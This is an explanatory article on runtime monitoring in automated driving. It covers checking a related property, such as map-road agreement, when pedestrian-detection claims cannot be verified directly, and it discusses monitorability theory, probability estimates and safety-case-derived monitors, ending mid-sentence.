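# Monitoring related properties at runtime when a safety claim cannot be checked directly

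## Why some safety claims cannot be checked while the system runs

Runtime monitoring means observing a system while it operates and reporting whether its behaviour satisfies a stated property. It works best when the property concerns something the system can measure directly, such as speed or temperature. Some of the properties that matter most for safety cannot be measured this way, so engineers monitor a related property that they can check.

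The main example is automated driving. A neural network processes a car's camera images and must detect every pedestrian in the car's path, because the car will not brake for a person the network misses. Nothing on board reports whether the network has detected them all. However, a monitor can use the car's street map and estimated position to compare the road layout the network predicts with the layout on the map. *Street-Map Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (von Rueden, Wirtz et al., 2021) tested this check on recorded street scenes. A side street that appears on the map but not in the prediction indicates an error somewhere, but the comparison does not check whether the network has detected pedestrians.

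A *safety claim* is a statement that a system is acceptably safe in some respect, which its developers must support with argument and evidence. The *target property* is the condition the claim requires, in this case that the network detects every pedestrian in the car's path. The *monitored property* is a different condition, which engineers check during operation because it bears on the target property. In this case, it is that the predicted road agrees with the map. A *runtime monitor* is the component that observes the running system and reports whether a stated property holds. *Ground truth* is the correct answer that one could score a prediction against, such as a list of where every pedestrian really stood.

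Roads, buildings and traffic lights are *static features*, parts of the scene that stay in place, so a map can include them. The network predicts the road by *semantic segmentation*, which assigns a class such as road, car or building to every pixel of the image. The car also needs *localization*, an estimate of its position and heading, for example from satellite signals, to pick the right piece of map.

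Developers make their safety claims in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an automated car, the stated use includes an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is designed to drive in. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, and that regulation is based on the safety case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

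### From perception to control

An automated driving system usually works in stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, prediction estimates where each road user will go next, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, has a module for each of these stages. *EvoEye* (2026), which compares runtime monitors on Apollo, runs all the stages so that perception errors reach the later modules. Some earlier test set-ups bypassed perception and gave the driving system true data from the simulator.

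*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports tests of 54 scenarios in the driving simulator Carla. All 54 ended safely when the controllers received the simulator's true observations. When they received the output of a learned perception module, only 9 ended safely, and in the other 45 the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The scenarios are too few and too artificial to show how often such cars crash, but only the perception input changed between the two sets of runs, so that change caused the failures.

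A perception system can detect an object and still misidentify it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) cites a fatal crash in which the driving software classified a pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The rest of the system relied on a prediction of the pedestrian's path that changed with the classification.

A monitor that checked perception directly would therefore be very valuable. Four obstacles can prevent such a check: the ground truth is missing, the property extends beyond the observed run, the claim is about a rate, or nobody has fully specified the property.

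### Ground truth is missing during operation

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) call a failure silent when the detector confidently returns nothing although objects are present. They define a failure label z(x) for an image x, which is 1 if at least one person in the ground truth has no matching detection and 0 otherwise. A detection matches a person when the predicted and true boxes overlap in at least half of the area they cover together.

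The definition of z is exact, but computing it requires the true boxes, which a human annotator draws and which aren't available during a drive. Without them, a monitor would have to locate the pedestrians correctly itself. A component that could do this would be a better pedestrian detector than the network being monitored, so the engineers would use it instead of the network.

Researchers can train a second model to predict the label. Zimmermann's group trained such a monitor on photographs with annotated people. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with the output of a general-purpose vision model and rejects images on which the two diverge. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. In the images that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, which still left about 15 of every 100 people undetected in images passed as safe.

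Results for a monitor of laser-scanner data are less encouraging. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) looked for signs of missed road users in the internal activity of a 3D object detector over several successive frames. In their test recordings, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead in 918 of 6,019 frames. The monitor's AUROC was 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a higher failure score to a randomly chosen frame with a miss than to one without. With the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one, which is too often for a car to brake at every alarm.

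The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that frames with misses tend to be crowded, so some other object in the frame receives a high score. The detector may also produce no candidate detection at all for a person it misses, which leaves no low score for a monitor to flag.

Adding a second sensor does not solve the problem, because it only provides another prediction, and both sensors may miss the same person. A correction method with a mathematical guarantee does not solve it either. In the Carla study, a module that corrected the perception output at runtime made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the true state of the scene lay outside the range of states that the module had inferred from the perception output, which the guarantee assumed would never happen. The researchers could find the broken assumption in the logs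 afterwards because a simulator stores the true state, but a car in traffic has no such record to check against.

### The property extends beyond the observed run

Even a monitor that could observe every relevant event would have only the part of the drive that had already happened. Computer scientists model a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, called a *trace*, and a property as the set of traces that satisfy it. A monitor receives only a finite beginning of one trace. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses a logic with three verdicts on such a beginning: true if every possible continuation satisfies the property, false if every possible continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise.

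"The car never crosses a solid line" is shown to be false at the first crossing, but it cannot be confirmed while the drive continues. "The car eventually parks" is confirmed when the car parks, but it cannot be shown to be false before then. Some properties can never be confirmed or shown to be false during a drive, such as the rule that whenever the system requests an emergency stop, the car eventually stops. This rule has the form □(r ⇒ ◇a), where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", r is the request and a is the stop. It remains undecided after any finite drive because the system could still make further requests with no stop afterwards, which would violate the rule, or the car could stop at every later step, which would satisfy it.

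Engineers usually respond by adding a deadline. If the car must stop within ten seconds of a request, the monitor can report a violation as soon as the ten seconds run out. This is sensible, but it replaces the original property with a stricter one. A car that stops after eleven seconds violates the new rule even though it satisfies the original.

Other properties concern several runs at once. Consider the requirement that if the car can brake in a given situation, it cannot also accelerate in that same situation. A single drive shows only one of the two actions, so it cannot reveal a violation. In *If At First You Don't Succeed*, Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb study properties of this kind for a server instead of a car, and show that a monitor can detect some of the violations by combining evidence from repeated executions. If the conflict arises only after some earlier event, two runs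 may have reached different internal states by then, so comparing them is not enough unless there are grounds to assume that the system responds to that event in the same way each time. Users can restart a scene in a simulator as often as they like, but they cannot repeat a moment of a drive on a public road.

A property is *monitorable* if a monitor could reach a verdict on it, but the literature defines this in several ways. The weakest definition that Amjad and colleagues compare requires at least one finite observation that would settle whether the property holds. A stricter definition, due to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, requires that a verdict remain possible no matter how the run has begun. The property "either the car passes its self-test at the second step, or it keeps returning to its depot forever" meets only the weaker definition. A passed self-test would settle it at once,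 but after a failed one, no finite observation could.

Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, defines a monitor as a machine with a set of states, a starting state and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the latest event. For some combinations of state and event, the rule gives no next state. If the machine reaches one of these, it cannot continue and reports a violation. Roşu proves that the properties such machines can monitor are exactly the *safety properties*.

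"Safety property" is a technical term and differs from "safety claim". A property is a safety property if nothing that happens later can undo a violation of it. "The variable x is always positive" is a safety property even in a program that could not hurt anyone.

The theorem places few requirements on a monitor, as half of its proof shows by constructing one for any safety property. The monitor's state is the entire history so far, and it accepts the next event only if the extended history is still allowed. The monitor may need infinitely many states, and Roşu's definition permits a rule that no computer program could carry out.

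He then shows that monitoring can be arbitrarily hard. Take any set S of whole numbers and consider a stream of ones and zeros. The property allows the stream to continue with ones forever, but it allows a first zero only if the number of ones before it is in S. Anything may follow that zero. When the first zero arrives, a monitor must therefore decide whether the number of ones so far is in S. For some sets no algorithm can decide this, and for others an algorithm exists but the computation it needs can be arbitrarily large. A monitor that stores everything it has observed also needs more memory with every event, so it is unsuitable for a car's computer, which has a fixed amount.

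In the pedestrian example, "the network detects every pedestrian in the car's path" is a safety property in Roşu's sense, because nothing that happens later can undo a miss. By the theorem, a monitor for it exists in principle. That monitor would have to read events such as "pedestrian present, not detected", which the car does not generate because it lacks the ground truth about which pedestrians are present.

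### The claim is about a rate or a residual risk

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) sketches a safety case for a camera-based object detector. Its top-level goal is that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the detection function is acceptable. Developers do not claim that a network will never miss anyone. Residual risk is what remains after they have taken their safety measures. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a function that works as built, such as when the network fails to recognise a person in fog even though no part has broken. A separate argument covers hardware faults and ordinary design faults.

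Engineers derive requirements on the network from such a goal. Burton and colleagues give the example of requiring the network to locate people from a specified distance, with specified lateral accuracy and specified rates of misses and false detections. These figures may depend on the car's speed or the time left before a collision.

A system cannot violate a limit on its failure rate in a single moment. Suppose the requirement allows one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and encounters are independent. A network that exactly meets the requirement has a roughly 10% chance of missing somebody in its first 1,000 encounters, so one miss does not refute the claim. A network ten times worse has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a miss, so a clean record of that length does little to confirm the claim. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000,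 the developers would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a miss, and somebody would have to verify that no pedestrian was missed in any of them.

In the three-valued logic, the verdict on a long-run rate is always "undecided", because what happens after any finite record could bring the average to any value. Statistical methods can still build confidence in a claim about the rate, but they need months of data from fleets of cars, and a monitor in one car has to report within a fraction of a second.

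Regulators ask for claims of this kind. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also keep monitoring and reporting its performance after deployment. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the January draft set no single pass-or-fail performance figure. "Unreasonable" is thus a judgement on a whole body of evidence. Burton and colleagues list runtime checks among the sources of that evidence, but no check in a car can detect the moment when the risk becomes unreasonable.

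### The property has no complete specification

Every monitor evaluates a rule. The rule for "the program never divides by zero" fits into a line of code, but a rule for "the network detects every pedestrian" would have to specify which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. Engineers train networks on examples because nobody knows how to write such a rule. As Burton and colleagues point out, the training data take the place of the specification.

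Training examples specify correct behaviour only for the cases they contain. An automated car's training set may include thousands of adults on pavements but no one carrying a wardrobe across a junction. It contains few dangerous situations, either because they are rare or because collecting examples would put people at risk. After training, pedestrians' appearance also changes, and other drivers adjust to the presence of automated cars.

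Researchers define a miss in different ways. Zimmermann and colleagues require a predicted box to overlap the true one by half. Yatbaz and colleagues accept a detection whose centre lies within three metres of the object's true centre, measured along the ground, and they count only objects up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Under the three-metre rule, a detector succeeds even if it places a pedestrian 2.5 metres from where they stand, which at the kerb can be the difference between waiting on the pavement and being in the lane. Both rules are reasonable for comparing monitors in an experiment, but neither is the property in the safety claim, because whether a 2.5-metre error matters depends on the car's speed, the street layout and what the person does next.

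Agreement between a predicted road and a mapped one is much easier to specify, because a program can calculate how much the two areas overlap. Engineers must still choose how much disagreement to tolerate, but they can set that limit as a number and check it during the drive.

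## What a passed or failed check says about the safety claim

Suppose the predicted road and the map disagree during a drive. What engineers can conclude about pedestrian detection depends on the logical relation between the target property, S, and the monitored property, Q. In the running example, S is that the network detects every pedestrian in the car's path, and Q is that the predicted road agrees with the map. Across monitors, the relation between S and Q can take four forms.

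| Relation between S and Q | If the check passes | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| S implies Q | S remains open | S is false |
| Q implies S | S is true | S remains open |
| Q is an assumption of a design-time proof of S | The proof applies to this run, as far as its model is right | The proof no longer applies, and S remains open |
| Q is only correlated with S | S becomes more probable | S becomes less probable |

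The map check belongs in the bottom row. Treating it as a higher-row check in a safety case would overstate what the car has checked.

### A weaker property than the target

If the safety claim S implies the monitored property Q, then every run that satisfies S also satisfies Q. A run that violates Q must therefore violate S, so a failed check refutes S. A passed check does not prove S, because a run can satisfy Q and still violate S.

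Some software builds monitors of this kind automatically. Spot, for example, is a library that converts temporal-logic formulas into automata. Its documentation page *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor* uses the example of a button and two lights. Whenever somebody presses the button, the red light must be on until the green light comes on. The formula is G(press → red U green), where G means "always" and U means "until". U also requires the green light to come on eventually.

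The monitor for this formula has two states, idle and waiting. It moves from idle to waiting if somebody presses the button while red is on and green is off, and it returns to idle when green comes on. If both lights are off when somebody presses the button, or while the monitor is waiting, it has no move and reports a violation.

If the red light stays on forever and the green light never comes on, the system violates the formula, but the monitor stays in its waiting state and reports nothing. The monitor actually checks the weaker property G(press → red W green), where W, "weak until", also allows red to stay on forever. To get this property, Spot takes an automaton for the original formula, deletes the parts from which no satisfying run can continue, and drops the condition on what must happen infinitely often.

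No other construction would detect more violations. Amjad and colleagues define the *safety closure* of a property as the set of runs that no finite observation can show to violate it. This is the smallest safety property that contains the original one, and for the two lights it is the version with W. For some other properties, a monitor for the closure would never raise an alarm. For example, no finite drive can refute the rule that the car eventually stops after every emergency stop request, so the closure of that rule contains every possible run.

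A passed check can be weak evidence for the safety claim. When the claim S implies the monitored property Q, the probability of S after a pass is P(S)/P(Q). If S holds in 90% of runs and Q in 95%, a pass raises the probability of S from 90% to about 94.7%. The closer P(Q) is to 1, the less a pass raises the probability of S.

### A stronger property than the target

Adding a deadline to the emergency-stop rule makes it stricter. A system that stops in time has also satisfied the original rule for that request, but one that misses the deadline could still satisfy the original rule by stopping later.

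*Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes an incident where such a deadline might have helped. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flamed out over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer gave correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them to the pumps. The requirement was that the pumps eventually run, and a monitor could have checked that they ran at least once per hour. An hour without pumping would have been a good reason to alert the crew, even though it would not have refuted the original requirement.

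Trajectory checks in automated driving also use a property stronger than the target, which is that the car does not collide. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving manoeuvre comes with a fail-safe trajectory that the car can switch to. A verifier checks that the area the car would occupy on this trajectory does not overlap the areas that other road users could occupy under worst-case assumptions. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar check to driving decisions made by a language model. It guarantees collision-free driving as long as other road users behave consistently with the assumed traffic rules and motion models.

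A failed check of this kind is often a false alarm. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that computes a set certain to contain every state a vehicle could reach within a fixed time. It then checks whether this set overlaps an unsafe set, made up of obstacles and the edges of a racetrack. If the two don't overlap, the vehicle is safe for that period. If they do, the vehicle may still be safe, because the computed set is larger than the true set of reachable states, so the algorithm uses any remaining computation time to tighten the estimate.

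Nobody has a check of this strength for pedestrian detection, and the trajectory checks depend on detection. A verifier can work out worst-case areas only for road users it knows about. If the network misses a pedestrian and nothing else reports them, the fail-safe trajectory can pass the check and still go through the place where they are standing. "No overlap" implies "no collision" only if the list of road users is complete.

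### Assumptions behind a proof

Rushby recommends that developers state such conditions as hypotheses of a theorem. With D for the design, the theorem has the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, D ⊢ S

which means that S follows from the design together with the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Developers prove the theorem before the system goes into use, and monitors then check during operation whether the assumptions hold. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, explain why this part has to wait: developers cannot establish assumptions about the environment until they know what the environment is.

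A proof is about a model, whereas the safety claim is about a real system. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from one to the other as

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the material used at design time, such as training data, w is the real system, and e is its environment. The combination of these four is u. Ĝ is the guarantee proved for the model, and G is the corresponding guarantee for the real system. The guarantee transfers from the model to the real system if the assumptions A hold for u. A must therefore include the assumption that the model describes the real system well enough, and a monitor usually checks only a few of the others.

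Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, tried this with a simulated service robot. Their target property was that the robot never collides with anything while it is moving. They modelled the robot and its obstacles in UPPAAL, a model checker, which is a program that searches the possible runs of a model for violations. The robot treats an obstacle as a danger when the distance between them falls to

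d = (robot's braking distance) + (distance the obstacle can cover while the robot brakes) + (buffer)

The middle term depends on how fast obstacles can move, with an assumed maximum of 0.2 metres per second. During operation, a monitor checks whether obstacles stay within this limit. If an obstacle exceeds it within the robot's reaction area, the robot brakes to a stop.

The researchers kept the assumed limit on obstacle speed at 0.2 metres per second and varied both the obstacle's real maximum speed and the radius of the reaction area. When the radius was too small, the robot collided even with obstacles that kept to the limit. The monitored assumption held in those runs, but the proof also required a reaction area large enough for the robot to brake in, which the monitor did not check. With a large radius, collisions still occurred if the obstacle was too fast. In other tests, the robot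 stopped in time even though the obstacle exceeded the limit.

The proof also did not cover the robot's software, which Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote by hand from the UPPAAL model. They acknowledge that such a translation needs its own verification. A monitor can also process its input incorrectly. Sokolsky and colleagues point out that an input library may change the format of the data before the monitored code receives it, so they add a verification step before deployment to ensure that an alarm would correspond to a real violation of the assumption.

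A violated assumption does not by itself show whether the target property holds, because, as Rushby notes, the system may not need that assumption in its current situation. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give conditions under which a violation is informative. They call a model *safety-relevant* up to a bound e₁ if at most a share e₁ of the real system's runs that the model does not include are safe. They define a bound e₂ for the assumptions in the same way, using the model's runs that the assumptions exclude. The probability that a run is safe although it violates the assumptions is then at most e₁ + e₂. If both bounds were 5%, at least 90% of such runs would be unsafe.

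Small bounds are hard to achieve, because a model that includes more of the real system's safe behaviour is also harder to verify. Ruchkin's group tested the approach on a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Each system had two monitors, and each monitor estimated the probability that one assumption held. For the car, the individual monitors predicted safety with AUROCs of 0.699 and 0.674, and the product of their estimates reached 0.784. For the underwater vehicle, the individual monitors reached 0.796 and 0.659, and the product reached 0.821. Even with a verified controller, monitoring the assumptions gave a useful but far from certain prediction of safety.

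Some assumptions cannot be monitored. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists several kinds of property that a monitor could check, such as uncertainty bounds and operating conditions, but notes that not every verified property is directly monitorable. Rushby gives the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005. A unit that supplied motion data to the autopilot restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart algorithm assumed at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs. A monitor for that assumption would have had to identify the faulty accelerometers, and fault tolerance is hard because engineers cannot always detect faulty components.

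Perception poses the same problem. Developers might prove that a car brakes in time for every pedestrian its network reports far enough away. To extend the proof to every pedestrian on the road, they must assume that the network reports them all, which is the target property again. This assumption often goes unstated. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, while 53.8% concerned modelling.

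### Why agreement with the map is only evidence

The map check might still seem to give a firm answer about the road, if not about pedestrians. Let R be the property that the network's road prediction is correct. R does not imply agreement with the map unless three other conditions hold:

R ∧ (the map is right) ∧ (the position is right) ∧ (nothing blocks the view) ⇒ Q

If the check fails, at least one of the four conditions on the left is false, but the failure alone does not show which. For example, a parked lorry may hide a side street from the camera, and then the network is right not to mark a road there. Von Rueden and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out pixels that the network assigns to vehicles, vegetation and other classes that could hide the road.

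In their data, even a correct road outline could also match the map poorly. They compared the map with outlines from the dataset's ground truth using the *dice coefficient*, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average was only 0.50 with the recorded satellite positions, but 0.88 after the researchers corrected them. The outlines were the same both times, so most of the initial disagreement came from the positions.

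Agreement between the map and the road prediction does not prove that the prediction is right, because a position error can shift the map so that it happens to fit a wrong prediction.

The inference from road detection to pedestrian detection is even weaker, because neither property implies the other. A network can mistake a parking bay for road and still detect everyone in the scene, or outline the road perfectly and miss a child standing on it. The road check provides evidence about pedestrian detection only because some causes, such as glare or a dirty lens, can make both predictions wrong at once.

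### How far an alarm or a pass shifts the probability

An invented example shows how useful such a check can be. A detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. Half of these misses have causes that also spoil the road prediction, and the map check flags 80% of those. It flags 2% of all other frames, which is its false alarm rate. These other frames include the ones in which the detector misses a pedestrian for an unrelated reason. For 100,000 frames, this gives the following counts.

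| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss with a shared cause | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Miss with an unrelated cause | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| No miss | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,390 | 97,610 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,390 frames with an alarm, 410 contain a miss, so an alarm raises the probability of a miss from 1% to about 17%. Of the 97,610 frames that pass, 590 contain a miss, so a pass lowers the probability from 1% to 0.60%.

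If the detector and the road prediction shared no causes of failure, the check would flag 2% of the frames with a miss and 2% of those without, or 20 of the 1,000 misses and 1,980 of the other 99,000 frames. The probability of a miss would be 1% whether the check raised an alarm or passed. The check might still be excellent at finding road errors, but its result would give no information about whether the detector had missed a pedestrian.

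The same calculation works for other numbers. Let s be the share of misses with a shared cause, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the false alarm rate. Then

P(alarm | miss) = s·d + (1 − s)·f

which is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41 in the example. An alarm multiplies the odds of a miss by 0.41/0.02, or about 20, and a pass multiplies them by 0.59/0.98, or about 0.6.

An alarm is thus much more informative than a pass, although about 83% of alarms still occur in frames without a miss. If the engineers improve the comparison and cut the false alarm rate to 0.2%, the probability of a miss rises to about 67% after an alarm but stays at 0.60% after a pass. If they instead keep the 2% false alarm rate and catch every miss with a shared cause, the probability of a miss after a pass falls only to 0.50%, because the check still lets through nearly all the misses with unrelated causes.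 The proportion of misses with a shared cause therefore limits how much reassurance a pass can give, and developers can learn that proportion only by measuring it.

### Which outputs should fail together

The check is useful only if the monitored output fails when the target output does. If the road prediction came from its own camera and network, it could stay correct while glare made the pedestrian detector fail, and the check would pass. The road prediction is a better warning sign if it shares the detector's camera and as much of its network as possible. Safety engineers usually do the opposite, keeping components separate so that one cause cannot disable them all.

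Some evidence suggests that different visual tasks fail together. In *See Yourself in Others*, Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the errors in several predictions made from one image, including semantic segmentation and depth. The network estimated each task's errors more accurately when it used the correlations among the tasks. This result does not establish how often a missed pedestrian comes with a wrong road outline.

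If the reference (the map or the estimated position) is wrong in the same way as the road prediction, the two will agree and the error will go unnoticed. *Exposing and Addressing Cross-Task Inconsistency in Unified Vision-Language Models* (2023) includes a simulation of a model that performs two tasks. When the model made the same errors on both, its answers generally remained consistent with each other, even though they were wrong.

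More elaborate comparisons can also miss an error that two sensors share. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a method that tests whether the outputs of different perception modules are consistent. One version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the test results. When two sensors miss the same person, their detections do not conflict, so the smallest explanation is that neither has a fault.

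In the invented example, suppose the car estimates its position from the same camera images. In half of the cases the check used to catch, the glare that spoils the road prediction now also shifts the position estimate, so the map still seems to fit. The check then flags 210 of the 1,000 misses instead of 410. The probability of a miss falls to about 9.6% after an alarm and rises to 0.81% after a pass, so both results are less informative.

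The reference should also fail independently of the pedestrian detector. At the mouth of a tunnel, the change in light may blind the camera just as the car loses its satellite signal. The monitor then has no reliable position to compare against in the frames where the detector is most likely to miss a pedestrian.

A reference can use machine learning and still be independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) studies an architecture in which a simple, verified safety layer guards against the failures of a learned component. It proves that the safety layer can use the output of a second learned component without losing its guarantee against those failures, as long as the two components belong to separate branches of the software. The guarantee does not cover failures of the second component. By the same reasoning, a learned localization module could supply the position for a map check if it did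 not depend on the network under test, but its own errors would need a separate safeguard.

These probabilities describe ordinary causes of failure, but an attacker can choose a different one. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Fischer, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) showed that imperceptible changes to an image can make a network misclassify almost all pixels of one chosen class while its other predictions stay nearly unchanged. Attacks on pedestrian detectors remain a threat, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports higher success rates against several detectors than earlier methods. An attack that hides only the pedestrians leaves the road prediction intact, so the map check passes as often as it would on an empty street.

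## Choosing what to monitor and stating what it supports

A car could monitor hundreds of properties besides whether the predicted road agrees with the map, such as the age of its camera calibration or its software version. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) point out that engineers often choose whatever data are available or rely on their own judgement. The paper proposes deriving the monitors from the safety case instead, which gives each monitor a stated reason.

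### Finding what would defeat the safety case

Developers write a safety case before the system goes into use, so it contains predictions about how the system will perform and where people will use it. Some of these predictions are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when the system or its surroundings change. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy look for such failures in advance, in four steps:

1. Take the safety case and set it out as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the supporting claims below it and the evidence at the bottom.
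2. Ask of each element which foreseeable event during operation would defeat it, and write the answer as a *challenge claim*.
3. Name the *counter-evidence*, which is the observation that would support the challenge claim.
4. For each item of counter-evidence, define a monitor (what to observe), a criterion (how to judge the observation) and a trigger (the result that counts as counter-evidence).

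Their example is the object detection component of a self-driving car. In the safety case, the evidence that the component meets its safety requirement is that it passed its tests and that the developers designed it carefully. The argument from testing depends on further claims, such as that the test cases suit the roads the car will use and that the test platform resembles the real car. Any of these claims can become false after release. For instance, if a garage fits a different sensor, the test platform may no longer resemble the car, and the test results may no longer apply.

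Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine items of counter-evidence for this car. Three of them show how different the resulting monitors can be.

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance in operation | Pedestrians missed across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | The rate exceeds the rate in the test results by 10% |
| Conditions of operation | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar measurements | Images fall outside the range of the test images |
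| Software update | Version of the detection software | Any change of version | A version without approval is running |

The 10% margin depends on how well the component performed in testing. In the example, it did comfortably better than required, so a fleet that misses 10% more pedestrians than the tests predicted still meets the requirement. The trigger therefore gives the developers time to find out why the safety case no longer describes their cars.

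Detecting an increase this small takes a lot of driving. Suppose the tests found two misses per 1,000 miles, which puts the trigger at 2.2. A single car that performs exactly as tested still has about a 32% chance of three or more misses in any 1,000 miles, so a trigger applied to so few miles would often go off by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 10% increase, with a 5% chance of a false trigger, the developers need a record long enough for about 640 expected misses, or 320,000 miles. One car driving 100 miles a day would take almost nine years to drive that far, while 1,000 such cars would take a little over three days.

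Somebody also has to count the misses, which requires finding out later who was there, for example from reviewed recordings or incident reports. This is possible across a fleet over days or weeks, but it cannot make a car brake for the person in front of it. The count may also be incomplete, and if reviewers find only half of the misses, the true rate has to rise by 120% before the recorded rate exceeds the trigger.

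The software version is much easier to monitor, because the car can read it at every start and there is no doubt about the result. However, an unapproved version shows only that the test results may not apply to it, not that detection has become worse. The image check also works without ground truth and can run on every frame, but the network may detect everyone in an unusual image and miss somebody in an ordinary one.

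Engineers can use the procedure to challenge only what the safety case includes. If the developers never wrote down the assumption that the network reports every pedestrian, nobody will ask what would defeat it. Such omissions are likely, because few of the assumptions that Li and colleagues collected concerned perception. Engineers must also be able to foresee what would defeat an assumption. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrate the procedure on a simplified example and leave trials by independent engineers to later work, so there is no evidence yet that it leads to better monitors than experienced engineers would choose without it. It does let a reviewer trace each monitor to a claim and notice claims that have no monitor.

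### Impact assessment, rebuttal and restrictions on use

A trigger starts an impact assessment, in which engineers review every branch of the safety case that refers to the trigger, and sometimes other branches. For example, if the camera image drifts faster than the designers assumed, the engineers have to examine every claim about a subsystem that uses the camera, and these claims may be in different branches.

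A high miss rate could have several causes. The tests may have been unrepresentative, or the cars may be driving in unexpected conditions, in which case the engineers should examine the image monitor more closely. A subsystem involved in detection may be performing below its specification, or the engineers may have set the trigger badly. They also need to find out whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only the cars in one region.

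The engineers then either rebut the counter-evidence or act on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give examples of rebuttals for the miss rate: another subsystem still detects the pedestrians this one misses, or the misses came from a single case in conditions unlikely to recur. The engineers add the rebuttal to the safety case, where others can examine it.

If the developers have no rebuttal, they restrict how people may use the cars. They can exclude an environment, lower the maximum speed or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet. The restriction stays at the top of the safety case until they have fixed the problem.

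Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also accept the absence of significant incidents as a possible rebuttal. Over a short period this is weak evidence, because serious collisions are rare even for a car that fails to detect too many pedestrians. An argument that a second subsystem compensates is stronger, provided the developers have measured how often both subsystems fail to detect the same person.

An organisation has to carry out the assessment. Depending on the monitor, the data may come from manufacturers, fleet owners, independent garages or private owners, possibly in several countries. A trigger has no effect if the garage that records a camera fault never sends the record to the people who maintain the safety case.

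### Where to place the monitor

Once engineers know what counter-evidence they want, they must decide where in the system to look for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture in which a *guard* monitors a component that uses machine learning. If the component leaves its permitted operating region, a recovery function responds, for example by slowing or stopping the vehicle. The paper distinguishes environment, health and behaviour guards.

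An *environment guard* checks the component's inputs for conditions in which it performs poorly. A photocell on a drone that detects bad lighting is a simple example. Subtler differences from the training data are harder to detect. One method trains the network to give a confidence value c along with its prediction P. During training, the software calculates the error not for P but for the mixture

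cP + (1 − c)T

where T is the correct answer. By lowering c, the network moves the mixture closer to the correct answer, but each low value incurs a penalty. The network therefore learns to give low confidence mainly where its prediction is likely to be wrong. The value c is not a probability, so engineers must test which values are low enough to count as a warning, and they must repeat this calibration after every change to the network.

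A *health guard* checks the component's internal state or how stable its output is. For example, software can make many slightly altered copies of an image, mainly changing the features that most influence the prediction, and calculate the proportion for which the network gives the same answer. A low proportion means that the prediction is fragile. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this method cannot replace an environment guard, because a network may give the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar image and all its altered copies.

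A *behaviour guard* checks whether the component's inputs and outputs stay within specified bounds. It works only if engineers can say what normal behaviour is, which may depend on circumstances, as a safe speed depends on the weather. It misses errors that stay within the bounds.

Bloomfield and colleagues pose two feasibility questions for any such design:

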